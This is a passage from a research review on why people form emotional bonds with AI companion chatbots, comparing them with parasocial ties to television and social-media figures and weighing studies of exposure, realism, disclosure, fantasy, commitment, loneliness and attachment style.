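A chatbot can imitate mutual disclosure well. In a four-week study by Smith and colleagues, a language model classified more than 300,000 messages between participants and ChatGPT, and found that the text version of ChatGPT disclosed about as much as the participants did. In a separate three-week study, chatbots that disclosed things about themselves drew more disclosure from users and seemed more intimate to them. Imitated disclosure can evidently have some of the same effects as real disclosure.

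It is harder for a chatbot to imitate having something to lose in the relationship. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, lists shared vulnerability among the parts of empathy that remain uniquely human. A chatbot can say that it would be hurt if the user left, and the user may believe it, but the company is the one that would lose a customer.

The five parts also give a clearer answer to whether the bond is parasocial. The term "parasocial interaction" is misleading because the exchange is two-way, and Banks is right about that. "Parasocial relationship" fits better because a bond with a chatbot is still one-sided in its stakes and largely one-sided in its influence. Maeda and Quan-Haase have the stronger argument about this underlying relationship.

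### When a media figure answers

Social media let celebrities answer their fans long before companion apps became popular, so it is possible to study what a reply adds to a parasocial relationship. Bond (2016), in *Following Your "Friend"*, surveyed 316 adolescents about media figures they followed on Twitter. Those whose favourite had replied to them or reposted one of their messages had stronger parasocial relationships than those who had never had such contact. The results did not depend on how realistic the figure was, though Bond had expected them to.

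This fits the idea that a reply deepens the bond, but the survey measured everyone only once. Devoted fans probably write to celebrities more often and so get more replies, which would produce the same pattern even if the replies had no effect on the bond.

For *Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers*, Tolbert and Drogos (2019) surveyed 161 children aged 9 to 12 about their favourite YouTuber. After controlling for age, sex, race, viewing time and how similar the child felt to the YouTuber, they found that children who had received more replies to private messages reported stronger bonds, with a standardised effect of 0.18. Replies to public comments made no detectable difference. Together, the two kinds of reply explained about 2% of the variation in bond strength.

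The evidence is too weak to conclude that only personal replies matter. Only 5.5% of the children, or eight or nine of them, had received a private reply. The published figures may also contain a mistake. In the analysis of replies, the results for the control variables are identical to those in an analysis of a different outcome, how much the child wanted to be like the YouTuber. Tolbert and Drogos may have copied the wrong numbers into one of the tables, or the analysis of replies may have used the wrong outcome.

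On livestreaming sites such as Twitch, viewers type into a shared chat during the broadcast, and the streamer may read a message aloud and answer it. Kowert and Daniel (2021) call the resulting bond "one-and-a-half-sided". They distinguish it by its potential for reciprocal communication, strong sense of community, high emotional engagement and greater feeling of the streamer's presence. Several of these features don't depend on getting a reply. A viewer may feel attached to a streamer partly because of the other people in the chat, who are absent from a private conversation with a companion app.

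The older explanations for why people bond with media figures still seem to apply when the figure can reply. *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming* (2021) found that the streamer's characteristics were more important predictors than those of the viewer or the relationship. Schramm and colleagues found that attractiveness, credibility and perceived similarity help explain bonds with influencers as well as with people on television. They also ask whether "parasocial" is still the right term once genuine contact becomes central. *What else is new about social media influencers?* already modifies the term, using "trans-parasocial relation" for bonds on platforms where the figure can respond.

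Research on children's learning hints at another way replies might matter. Tolbert and Drogos summarise earlier findings that children are more likely to learn a lesson from a character they know, and that they need to feel the character resembles a person. A character that answers a child's own words might well seem more like a person, but neither finding tests this, because a character can be familiar and resemble a person without replying.

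A further problem with applying these findings to chatbots is that a reply from a singer with millions of followers is rare, and fans know it. The reply may affect a fan because it singles them out. A private reply from a YouTuber is both rarer and more personal than a public one, so the study of tweens can't show which quality explains its effect. A chatbot's replies are personal but not rare, so if rarity explains the effect of a celebrity's reply, the Twitter result will not transfer to chatbots. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spent 20 minutes talking with a human partner, in person or online, or with a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations had the most positive tone, yet participants found the humans more responsive and more likable.

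### Which findings can be carried over for testing

Whether the bond is called parasocial matters less for predicting attachment than why an earlier finding held. A finding that is true of both television figures and human friends is a good candidate to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot falls somewhere between the two in most rows of the table. The first and last rows are exceptions, since a chatbot replies more reliably than any friend and has less at stake than a television host, who needs an audience. Neither the research on television figures nor the research on friendship includes a comparable case for outcomes that depend on guaranteed replies or the absence of stakes.

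The findings from audience research most likely to apply to chatbots are about the person who forms the bond, such as the role of loneliness or attachment anxiety, because people bring these to a relationship whether or not the other party can answer. Findings about how the figure comes across, for example as similar or authentic, are also worth testing, since they have already held for both television and social media. So are findings about how people think about or miss a figure between encounters, and how they react when it disappears, because in both cases they are responding to someone who is absent.

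Findings that depended on the figure not replying are unlikely to apply to chatbots. Scores for parasocial interaction are the obvious example, and the small growth in MacNeill's television study may be another. Viewers also could not be hurt by a drama character's cold response to a confession, but Smith and colleagues describe chatbot users who felt unsupported and disconnected after a scripted or impersonal reply.

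Theories of human relationships are a better starting point for understanding the exchange itself. The intimacy process model holds that closeness grows when one person reveals something and the other responds in a way that makes the first feel understood, validated and cared for. This depends on how responsive the partner seems, so the model can apply to a chatbot regardless of whether the chatbot cares. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports supporting research in which closeness tended to follow from feeling understood and validated.

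Rupprechter and colleagues recommend theories of computer-mediated communication, which deal with people who know each other through a screen. One of these, Walther's hyperpersonal model, explains how people who meet only in text can feel closer than they would face to face, partly because each fills gaps in what they know about the other with flattering guesses. Maeda and Quan-Haase treat much the same behavior as a sign of a parasocial relationship. But if two humans also do this with each other, it cannot by itself show that a bond is one-sided.

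According to self-expansion theory, people enjoy new relationships partly because a new partner brings unfamiliar interests and qualities, and the excitement fades as the partner becomes familiar. Smith and colleagues expect this to happen faster with chatbots that adapt to their users, since such a chatbot mostly reflects the user's own personality. Under Tukachinsky and Stever's stage model, the bond would instead keep deepening. A study that followed users for several months could test these predictions against each other if it measured excitement and attachment separately. The separate measures are needed because excitement can fade while attachment remains, as often happens in long marriages.

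## What makes people feel close to an AI companion

Audience research offers five main explanations for why some parasocial bonds are stronger than others. Viewers tend to bond more with a figure who resembles them, attracts them, seems real or authentic, appears often, or speaks to them directly. All five could also apply to a chatbot. But a chatbot user can do things that a viewer cannot, such as confiding in the companion or changing its personality, and these may matter more.

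### Talking more often, and what language models changed

Repeated exposure should strengthen a bond because each encounter makes the figure more familiar and adds to what feels like a shared history. An early chatbot study found the reverse. Croes and Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, asked 118 people to have seven five-minute conversations with Mitsuku, a prize-winning scripted chatbot, over three weeks. According to the summary in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants felt less drawn to Mitsuku over time, told it less about themselves, and did not regard it as a friend at the end.

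Croes and Antheunis, who published the study in 2021, had explained the decline in an interview with van Zundert (2019), *Interview on chatbots*. They said the first conversation impressed people, but Mitsuku then began to repeat itself, barely remembered earlier chats and sometimes gave replies that made no sense. It also kept reminding people that it was a robot.

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022) reached a very different result in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, for which they interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. Bonds formed gradually, mostly in line with social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by revealing more about themselves, including more personal things. Users varied widely in when they began to confide and what happened next. Bonds deepened when Replika could take part in many kinds of interaction and met needs for company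 or self-reflection. Technical problems and unpredictable events hindered bonds and sometimes ended them.

The difference in results may be due to the participants as well as the better chatbot. Skjuve's participants had chosen Replika themselves, and some had already used it for as long as eight weeks. Anyone who disliked it in the first few days had probably left before the interviews began. Most Mitsuku participants were students whom the researchers had assigned to talk to it.

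Large language models have since removed much of what people disliked about Mitsuku. They write each reply from scratch, so they repeat themselves less and make sense more often, and developers can give them the text of earlier conversations. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), which is closer in design to the Mitsuku study, found that people did become more attached to such chatbots. The team, mostly from Microsoft, followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. They asked 89 of them to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters, such as stress or a difficult relationship. The other 60 used AI as they normally would.

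Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the chatbot rose by an average of 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference was 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64), so the extra conversation probably increased attachment, but the effect could be tiny or large. Percentages also make the change look bigger than it was, because moving from 1 (strongly disagree) to 2 (disagree) on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. The average rating was only 2.58, which is below neutral, although 40% of the active group agreed at the end that they felt attached.

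These people were not typical users either, because the researchers recruited people with high loneliness scores and favoured those who had used at least one of the four chatbots before. Attachment in the active group kept rising, but the gap between the groups did not widen significantly from week to week. The study therefore does not establish whether bonds with chatbots level off early, as bonds with a television character did in MacNeill's study.

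*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the first few conversations. The researchers surveyed 303 US users of Replika or Character.AI, an app on which people create and talk to characters. Then 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to "Study Bot", a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could draw on the participant's earlier sessions. After each session, they answered the same questions about Study Bot that they had answered about their own companion.

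The table shows how many points lower Study Bot's average rating was than the rating for people's own companions, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's Parasocial Interaction Scale | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Intensity of the bond | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
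| Feeling of mutual awareness | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Users' ratings of Study Bot dropped in the second week, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, and then recovered. By the fourth week, most ratings were about as far from those of the user's own companion as they had been in the first. The clearest exception was depth of self-disclosure, where the gap fell by almost half. Hwang and colleagues conclude that users' views of the two began to converge from the third week, but these results support a more modest conclusion.

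Dropout may explain part of the recovery. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and Hwang and colleagues report that less engaged participants were more likely to leave. They also estimate that most of the converging ratings would match after two to four more sessions. But that estimate extends a U-shaped curve beyond the data, and the curve would keep rising even if people's actual ratings leveled off.

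People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to rate Study Bot highly. Möri's Netflix study similarly found that some people bond readily with almost any character. Some of the closeness therefore comes from the user, who can feel it toward a new chatbot right away.

Regular contact is not enough to make people feel close to an AI companion. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group (22%) said they had carried on chatting, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group who had carried on playing. Carrying on with an activity is not the same as feeling close, and word games may simply be better at forming habits. Still, after three weeks of daily chats, most of the Replika respondents did not want more.

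*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* reports an "enormous variety of experiences", which an average would hide, among 11 people who were given a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot on WhatsApp for two months. Language models have made it much easier for people to grow close to a chatbot they did not choose, but many still don't.

### Seeming real

Audience researchers expect realism to strengthen a bond because it lets people respond to a figure with the feelings and habits they use for other people. The nearest equivalent in chatbot research is anthropomorphism, in which users attribute human qualities such as feelings or intentions to the machine.

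In Microsoft's study, participants who came to see the chatbot as more humanlike also tended to become more attached to it (*r* = 0.43, or about 18% shared variation). *Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance* (Ebner and Szczuka, 2025) found that anthropomorphism predicted a more intense relationship among people in romantic relationships with chatbots. Neither result shows whether people grow attached because a chatbot seems human or start to see it as human because they are attached.

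Guingrich and Graziano tested whether wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, and whether seeing it as humanlike makes it matter more to their social lives. On the first day, before learning which activity they would do, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company right then. In the Replika group, those who wanted it more later saw the chatbot as more humanlike (a rank correlation of 0.40). Lonelier participants did not see it as more humanlike.

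The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Each one-point increase in the desire for company went with a 0.54-point increase in anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism went with a 0.30-point increase in the reported effect on the person's social life. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

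Anthropomorphism mediated a little over half of the total effect of 0.29. The word-game group showed no such indirect effect, although some of its members attributed human qualities to the games too.

This chain is still correlational within the Replika group, because people were randomly assigned to use Replika, not to see it as humanlike. The outcome was also people's own opinion of how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their social interactions and relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike thought it had helped more, but their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health were no different. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did after one and two weeks, but that difference had disappeared by day 21.

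Hwang and colleagues tried to separate the different meanings of "humanlike". Their survey included seven perceptions of the companion, including general human-likeness, the capacity to feel, and agency. They define agency as the capacity to act, which includes remembering, planning, communicating and recognising emotions. When they analysed all seven together, only agency consistently predicted parasocial experience. Parasocial experience predicted engagement with the companion, and engagement predicted attachment. An AI companion may therefore seem real mainly because it is competent and responsive, and less because it appears to have feelings.

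However, Hwang and colleagues tested 840 possible chains of this kind, and all were statistically significant except those involving the emotional tone of what users disclosed. This pattern may arise because people who like their companion give it high marks on every question. The analysis that found agency to be the best predictor reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all the answers came from the same people in the same survey.

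Users can grow attached to a companion without believing it is a person. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants valued humanlike qualities, such as personal replies, but also qualities no human has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Some felt deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities such as sentience. Realism for a viewer generally means resemblance to a real person, but part of a companion's appeal is how it differs from one.

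This seems to conflict with the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, in which the AI's advantage depended on its being labeled as human. But their participants were talking to a stranger. Someone who has used Replika for months already knows it is an AI and may judge it by how it behaves.

### Being spoken to directly

Television viewers can feel noticed when someone on screen speaks to them directly. A chatbot speaks directly to its user in every message, so direct address might explain much of the closeness people feel.

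The last row of the table above counts against this. Hwang and colleagues asked whether people felt that the chatbot knew they were there and that the awareness was mutual. Study Bot scored almost as high as people's own companions in the first session, and the difference was never significant. Yet the bond with Study Bot was nearly a full point less intense, so feeling noticed cannot explain the gap in intensity.

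Direct address may still be necessary for a bond to begin. Testing this would require a chatbot that sometimes failed to address its user, and few people would keep talking to one. Direct address hardly varies among existing products, so it does little to predict which users will become attached.

### Attraction and similarity

Attraction includes liking someone's appearance and social attraction, which is researchers' term for thinking someone would make a good friend. Either gives a viewer a reason to come back. Social attraction to the chatbot Mitsuku fell over the seven conversations, and friendship never developed. This fits the idea that attraction matters, but dull conversations could explain both results.

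*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) compared several days of friendly conversation with a chatbot to a control condition in which the same participants wrote a journal. Participants rated the chatbot as more lifelike after the conversations than after journaling (3.28 against 3.00 on average), but no more likeable (3.73 against 3.77).

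The role of physical attraction is harder to judge. Many companion apps have avatars, and some users form romances, but bonds can be meaningful without being romantic. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for bonds with chatbots, found that romantic intimacy was a separate factor from support and companionship. A study of romantic users could therefore overstate how much attraction matters to other users.

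Perceived similarity has the least evidence of the five. People expect to get on with someone who shares their background or outlook, and find it easier to imagine how that person feels. Similarity was associated with stronger bonds in MacNeill's television study, but Hwang and colleagues did not include it among their 22 measures, and neither Microsoft's questionnaires nor Guingrich and Graziano's covered it.

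Similarity could also work differently with chatbots, because a chatbot may come to resemble its user by adapting to them, while a viewer has to find a character who already does. If the excitement then fades as quickly as Smith and colleagues expect, similarity might strengthen the bond at first and weaken it later. Researchers would have to measure similarity and closeness repeatedly to test this, and no study described here has done so.

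### Confiding and feeling understood

Because a chatbot answers, confiding in it could make users feel closer to it, as social penetration theory describes. According to *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), the theory also holds that how much people reveal depends on the rewards and costs they expect. People who confide in another person risk being judged, becoming a burden and having their secret repeated. A chatbot appears to lower the first two risks, but the company that runs it may keep a record of what users say.

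Participants opened up to Study Bot. Over four weeks, the gap in depth of self-disclosure between it and their own companions fell from 0.96 points to 0.54, while the gap in bond intensity fell only from 0.92 to 0.81. So confiding in a new chatbot did not quickly make it as important to them as their old one. When Hwang and colleagues analysed disclosure and engagement together, only engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence. A user who spends hours inventing stories with a companion may become as attached as one who confides in it.

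Some of the longer studies probably underestimate the effect of confiding. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. Microsoft's researchers told participants to leave out identifying details and reminded them repeatedly that staff could read the conversations. People who know a researcher may be reading are likely to hold back things they would tell a companion in private.

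The evidence that feeling understood matters is more direct. In Microsoft's study, ratings of the chatbot's empathy rose by 35% among active users and 9% in the comparison group. The 26-percentage-point difference has a confidence interval from 11 to 41, so it is more certain than the effect on attachment. One of the main reasons participants gave for becoming emotionally attached was that the chatbot seemed understanding and did not judge them. One participant felt that ChatGPT knew things about them that even close friends did not, and wrote: "They helped me feel smart, validated, and like a good person."

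Low expectations may explain some of this. Of the 59 active users who saw more empathy over time and said the chatbot's emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 said they had expected little or none. The same quality of reply might impress people less now that more of them are used to it.

Feeling understood does not always lead people to want a friendship. Active users ended the study more comfortable than the comparison group discussing personal struggles, stress, social problems and health with AI, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it. Of the 45 whose attachment had increased, 21 denied having formed an emotional attachment. They said the chatbot's style was unnatural, it had limited emotional intelligence, or they had no shared experiences with it. Some of them may have used "I feel attached" to mean little more than that they found the chatbot useful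 and would miss it.

### Shaping the companion

Replika users can choose the companion's name, appearance and role, such as friend or romantic partner, and every conversation gives the chatbot more to respond to. Shaping a companion could strengthen the bond by making the companion suit the user better. The effort could also strengthen it, because people often value what they have helped to make.

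In Ebner and Szczuka's survey of 92 people with chatbot partners, romantic fantasy explained more of the variation in relationship intensity than any other predictor. Anthropomorphism and an avoidant attachment style (discomfort with closeness) also improved the prediction, but loneliness did not. In a further 15 interviews, people described using fantasy to steer their conversations and wanting the chatbot to feel as human as possible. According to RC Trust's *falling for code was not the plan* (2026), an article from the researchers' own institute, participants imagined everyday situations, future meetings or a more human version of their partner. For some, this made up for what the chatbot could not do. Others described painful moments when they realised that the relationship could never exist in the physical world.

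Parasocial relationships involved fantasy long before chatbots. The men in Dayton who listened to "Lonesome Gal" had to imagine most of the relationship, and they kept what they imagined to themselves. A chatbot user can type the fantasy and receive the next part of the scene. This gives the user something new to imagine, so the fantasy can continue for months.

This is a plausible way for a bond to deepen, but the survey measured people only once, so it may be that people who are already in love fantasise more. Everyone in the sample was in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, so the study can't show whether fantasy leads people to begin one, or whether it matters in friendships.

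Elaborate fantasy does not always mean attachment. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes research on more than 5.7 million Character.AI chatbots and thousands of Reddit discussions, which found that the two main uses were intimate roleplay and exploring stories. Some of these users may love a character while others may feel more like a novelist, and counting roleplay sessions would not show which.

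### Why people stay

Closeness is not the same as commitment, which is the intention to keep a relationship going. The investment model, which the psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed for human couples, explains commitment with three variables:

commitment = (*a* × satisfaction) + (*b* × investment) − (*c* × quality of alternatives)

Satisfaction is how rewarding the relationship feels. Investment is whatever the person has put into it and would lose by leaving, such as time, effort and shared memories. The alternatives include other partners, friends or being alone. Researchers estimate the positive weights *a*, *b* and *c* from data.

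Branch, Wilson and Agnew (2013) applied the model to television in *Committed to Oprah, Homer, or House*. Viewers were more committed to a figure when they were more satisfied and had invested more, whether the figure was real, like Oprah Winfrey, or fictional, like Homer Simpson. Alternatives were less consistently related to commitment. The appeal of following no character at all was related to commitment only for fictional figures. Alternatives may matter less because viewers can easily follow several television figures at once, so one seldom has to replace another.

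Users should have unusually large investments in a companion that stores years of their conversations. Suppose commitment equals satisfaction plus investment minus the quality of alternatives, with each variable scored from 0 to 10. In the first month, a user's satisfaction is 6, investment is 1 and the quality of alternatives is 3, so commitment is 4. Three years later, satisfaction has fallen to 5, but investment has risen to 6 and the alternatives are unchanged. Commitment has doubled to 8, even though the user enjoys the companion less.

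If this is right, long use is poor evidence that someone is still happy with a companion. The model also implies that a rival app that could import the user's history would weaken commitment, because the user would lose less by leaving and would have a better alternative. At the time of their study, Hwang and colleagues found only two companion platforms that let users export their data, Replika and Character.AI. Even an exported history might not be enough to recreate the old companion's manner.

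Hwang's results fit the model loosely. Hwang measured bond intensity with questions about how special the companion was, including whether it was "irreplaceable". After four weeks, Study Bot scored within a quarter of a point of people's own companions on attachment but was still 0.81 points lower on intensity. Perhaps people can take comfort from a new chatbot within a month but need a longer history with it to feel that it is irreplaceable. But the gap could also exist because people had chosen and shaped their own companions.

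Direct tests with AI companions have been small so far. PsyPost's *new study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* reports on research by Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick into whether theories of human relationships can explain romances with Replika. According to Sex and Psychology, the sample was 29 users aged 16 to 72. They answered open-ended questions, which can show that people describe themselves as committed, but not how much satisfaction, investment and alternatives each contribute to that commitment. None of the follow-up studies in this section lasted longer than 12 weeks, so the prediction about years of stored conversation remains untested.

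### How well each predictor holds up

Strictly speaking, only the first five rows of the table can transfer from audience research. The next three describe what users do with a companion that replies. The last comes from research on couples and concerns commitment rather than closeness.

| Predictor | Verdict for AI companions | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived similarity | Untested | The main follow-up questionnaires left it out |
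| Attraction | Social attraction may transfer; physical attraction is untested | Mitsuku's dull conversation could explain the result |
| Realism | Transfers, although users need not think the companion is a person | Attachment may itself make a chatbot seem more human |
| Amount of exposure | Mixed: it can help, but only if the conversations stay rewarding | Dropout, and differences between people who choose a chatbot and people assigned one |
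| Being addressed directly | Untested as a cause; of little use for telling users apart | Every chatbot does it |
| Self-disclosure | Plausible, but engagement predicts attachment more consistently | Researchers discouraged participants from confiding freely |
| Feeling understood | Supported | Mostly users' own explanations, from a study in 2024 |
| Shaping and fantasy | Fantasy is the strongest known predictor among romantic users | One survey, with cause and effect unclear |
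| Investment | Likely to raise commitment over time | No study has lasted long enough |

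## Whether lonely and insecurely attached people bond more strongly

People who use the same companion for the same length of time can form very different bonds, perhaps partly because of what they were missing before they started. Research on television has mostly failed to support the idea that lonely people bond more strongly. Audience researchers call this idea the compensation hypothesis, since it assumes that people form parasocial bonds to make up for missing human ones.

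### Four decades of looking for the lonely viewer

The main test is a meta-analysis by Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, which pooled the results of 120 studies from four decades. It found no significant link between social deficiencies, such as loneliness, and parasocial relationships. Stronger bonds were instead associated with factors that also help people make friends, such as feeling similar to the other person. Tukachinsky and colleagues interpret this as evidence that parasocial relationships extend a person's social life rather than replace it.

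There may be real links in particular groups even if the average is non-significant. Older research hinted, for example, that for some people, only loneliness about family goes with stronger responses to media figures. Also, almost all the studies were correlational. If lonely people bond with characters, and the bonds then make them less lonely, the two effects would partly cancel out in a survey that measures everyone once.

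### A lonely evening and a lonely life

Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022), in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?*, argue that researchers had mostly asked about lasting loneliness, a general dissatisfaction with one's social life, when they should have asked about the passing need for company that comes and goes with circumstances. A television programme might make someone feel less cut off on a bad evening without changing what they think of their social life, and a questionnaire about life in general would miss that effect.

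Stein and colleagues point out that the 2020 meta-analysis contains some support for their view. More immediate social needs did correlate with parasocial interactions and relationships (*r* = 0.41, or about 17% shared variation). That correlation is high for this field, but part of it may come from overlap between the questions, since wanting company from a programme is similar to feeling that its host is a friend.

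Researchers had also rarely tested whether parasocial bonds make up for missing company. If they do, thinking about a favourite character should make people feel less lonely. Stein and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 151 German speakers. They randomly assigned participants to write about a favourite media character, write about a dearly loved friend or relative, or solve puzzles. Participants rated their current loneliness and mood before and after the task. The table shows the average change on five-point scales, where a negative number is an improvement.

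| Task | Loneliness | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a media character | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Writing about a friend or relative | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Solving puzzles | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Thinking about a character improved people's mood about as much as thinking about a friend, but it did not reduce their loneliness. The mood result is fragile because the difference between the character and puzzle groups only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047). The published confidence interval for that difference, −0.09 to 0.81, is not centered on the estimate of 0.41, which suggests a misprint at the lower end.

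Lonelier participants gained no more than others from thinking about a character. But few participants were very lonely, so the experiment was unlikely to detect such a difference. An earlier experiment by Derrick and colleagues found that thinking about a favourite television host eased loneliness, but it didn't measure the bond with the host. Neither experiment tested the effect of watching the character or host.

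If a bond improves mood without relieving loneliness, lonely people have no more reason than anyone else to form one. That would help explain why the meta-analysis found no link with loneliness. Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found, in research with 3,085 participants, that people rated these bonds as effective (*People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*). That belief could be enough to bring someone back to a character even if the loneliness remains.

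### Hurt by people they cannot avoid

Diaries offer a closer look at passing needs, because they record what people do in the days after something goes wrong. Murray, Gabriel and colleagues, in *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek out Symbolic Social Bonds?*, combined four diary samples from the United States and Britain, with 2,794 participants in all. "Symbolic social bonds" is their term for one-sided bonds with celebrities and fictional characters. Each day, participants reported:

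- how hurt or rejected people they knew had made them feel;
- how much time they had spent with friends, family or a partner, in person or online;
- how much time they had spent on favourites, such as a series, a book or a YouTube personality.

Murray and colleagues compared each person's days with that person's own average, so the result can't be explained by some people always feeling rejected and always watching a lot of television.

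On average, feeling hurt did not predict more time with favourites the next day, but it did after days when participants had also spent more time than usual with people close to them. Murray and colleagues explain this with a theory of how people manage the risk of rejection. Under this theory, people usually protect themselves by keeping away from someone who hurts them, and when they can't, they retreat to a figure who can't reject them.

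The data came from the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people could not get away from the rest of their household. A second study, which surveyed 691 undergraduates before the pandemic, found a similar pattern. Students who felt disconnected from others had spent more time than usual with favourites, but only if they had also seen a lot of people that week.

The effects are very small, however. After a day of unusually high contact, going from no hurt to the maximum would raise time with favourites by about 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Murray and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on time spent following the news, which they take as a sign that people wanted safety more than distraction. But the two estimates, 0.019 for favourites and 0.013 for news, are too close to support much of a contrast. The diaries also do not show whether participants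 were hurt by the same people they had spent the extra time with.

Even so, the result complicates the usual picture of compensation, in which the viewer is alone. The participants who turned to favourites had plenty of company, some of it perhaps unpleasant. People in this situation could easily open a companion app on their phones, even with family in the next room. Testing whether they do would take a similar diary study of companion users, with daily questions about hurt feelings, social contact and conversations with the chatbot.

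### Anxious and avoidant viewers

Loneliness is the feeling of having too little connection with others, whereas attachment anxiety and avoidance describe how a person tends to behave in close relationships, including good ones. Anxious people, who fear being abandoned, seek a lot of reassurance, while avoidant people, who are uncomfortable with closeness, prefer to rely on themselves.

In *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures*, MacNeill and DiTommaso (2021) review earlier studies and report that anxiously attached people tend to have stronger bonds with their favourite figures, while avoidant attachment has no consistent link to bond strength. The usual explanation is that media figures feel safe to people who fear rejection, because a media figure cannot lose interest in a particular viewer.

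MacNeill and DiTommaso tested this explanation with 200 adults from the United States and Canada. More anxious participants tended to choose favourites who were more apprehensive (*r* = 0.33), more tense (*r* = 0.27) and less self-reliant (*r* = −0.21). They did not show the preference for warm, emotionally stable and sensitive figures that would be expected if anxious people want safety. Avoidance was not related to any of the 16 traits in the questionnaire.

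Anxious viewers may like characters who resemble them, which would explain whom they choose but not why their bonds are stronger. The study casts doubt on the safety explanation but does not disprove it, because it did not measure bond strength and used only one question for each trait. A nervous character may also still feel safe to a viewer, because the character's nervousness has nothing to do with the viewer.

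The finding about anxiety also concerns how strong the bond is, not how much it grows. In Bond's COVID-19 survey, closeness to media figures rose more among people with low anxiety. Anxious people may form strong bonds early, which would leave less room for those bonds to grow. Nobody has tested this by following anxious and less anxious viewers from their first exposure to a character.

### Anxious and avoidant chatbot users

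If anxious people bond more with figures who cannot reject them, an AI companion should suit them, since it answers every message and seldom sounds impatient. Several surveys fit this expectation. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on chatbot use and dependence, describes work in which attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to AI, a tendency to anthropomorphise and problematic use were correlated. The review stresses that such surveys cannot show whether the insecurity came first.

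*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, another survey, examined whether problematic dependence on a companion was associated with how well it met users' basic psychological needs. The link was stronger among anxious users. The indirect association through need satisfaction was 0.13 at low anxiety and 0.22 at high anxiety, a modest difference that comes from an exploratory check on the main analysis.

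This result suggests that when a companion meets a person's needs, an anxious person is somewhat more likely to also depend on it. It does not show that anxious people grow more attached. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study of ChatGPT users that likewise treated anxious attachment as something that might strengthen or weaken a path to emotional dependence. The television studies measured bond strength, so neither result directly tests their finding.

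Avoidance made no consistent difference to bonds with television figures, but surprisingly, in the survey of people with chatbot partners described earlier, more avoidant participants had more intense relationships. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper, cites other studies in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with AI.

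Interviews in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) suggest a reason. The seven participants were undergraduates in romantic relationships who used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. The secure students used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts before or alongside talking to other people, while the avoidant students used it to keep some distance from others. One avoidant student would not usually go to a partner when emotions were strongest, but felt able to go to the AI at any time. A participant admitted that it might be "a crutch" for avoiding vulnerability with another person.

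Avoidant people may therefore use a chatbot to confide and get sympathy without another person learning their secrets or being owed the same attention later. Viewers don't owe a television character anything either, but they can't tell the character about a bad day.

Seven students are too few to establish this. None identified as anxious, so the interviews provide no comparison between anxious and avoidant students. The interviewers explained attachment theory and had participants choose a style before asking about AI, which may have encouraged answers that matched the chosen style. Secure students, like avoidant ones, found ChatGPT a safe place to express feelings and valued a listener that did not judge them.

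Some researchers measure anxiety and avoidance toward the AI itself. A person who is anxious in this sense wants reassurance from the chatbot and fears that it will respond inadequately. These scores help describe a relationship with a companion, but they cannot show who was likely to form one, because they measure a bond that already exists. Finding that out requires measuring attachment style in human relationships, ideally before the person starts using a companion.

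### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

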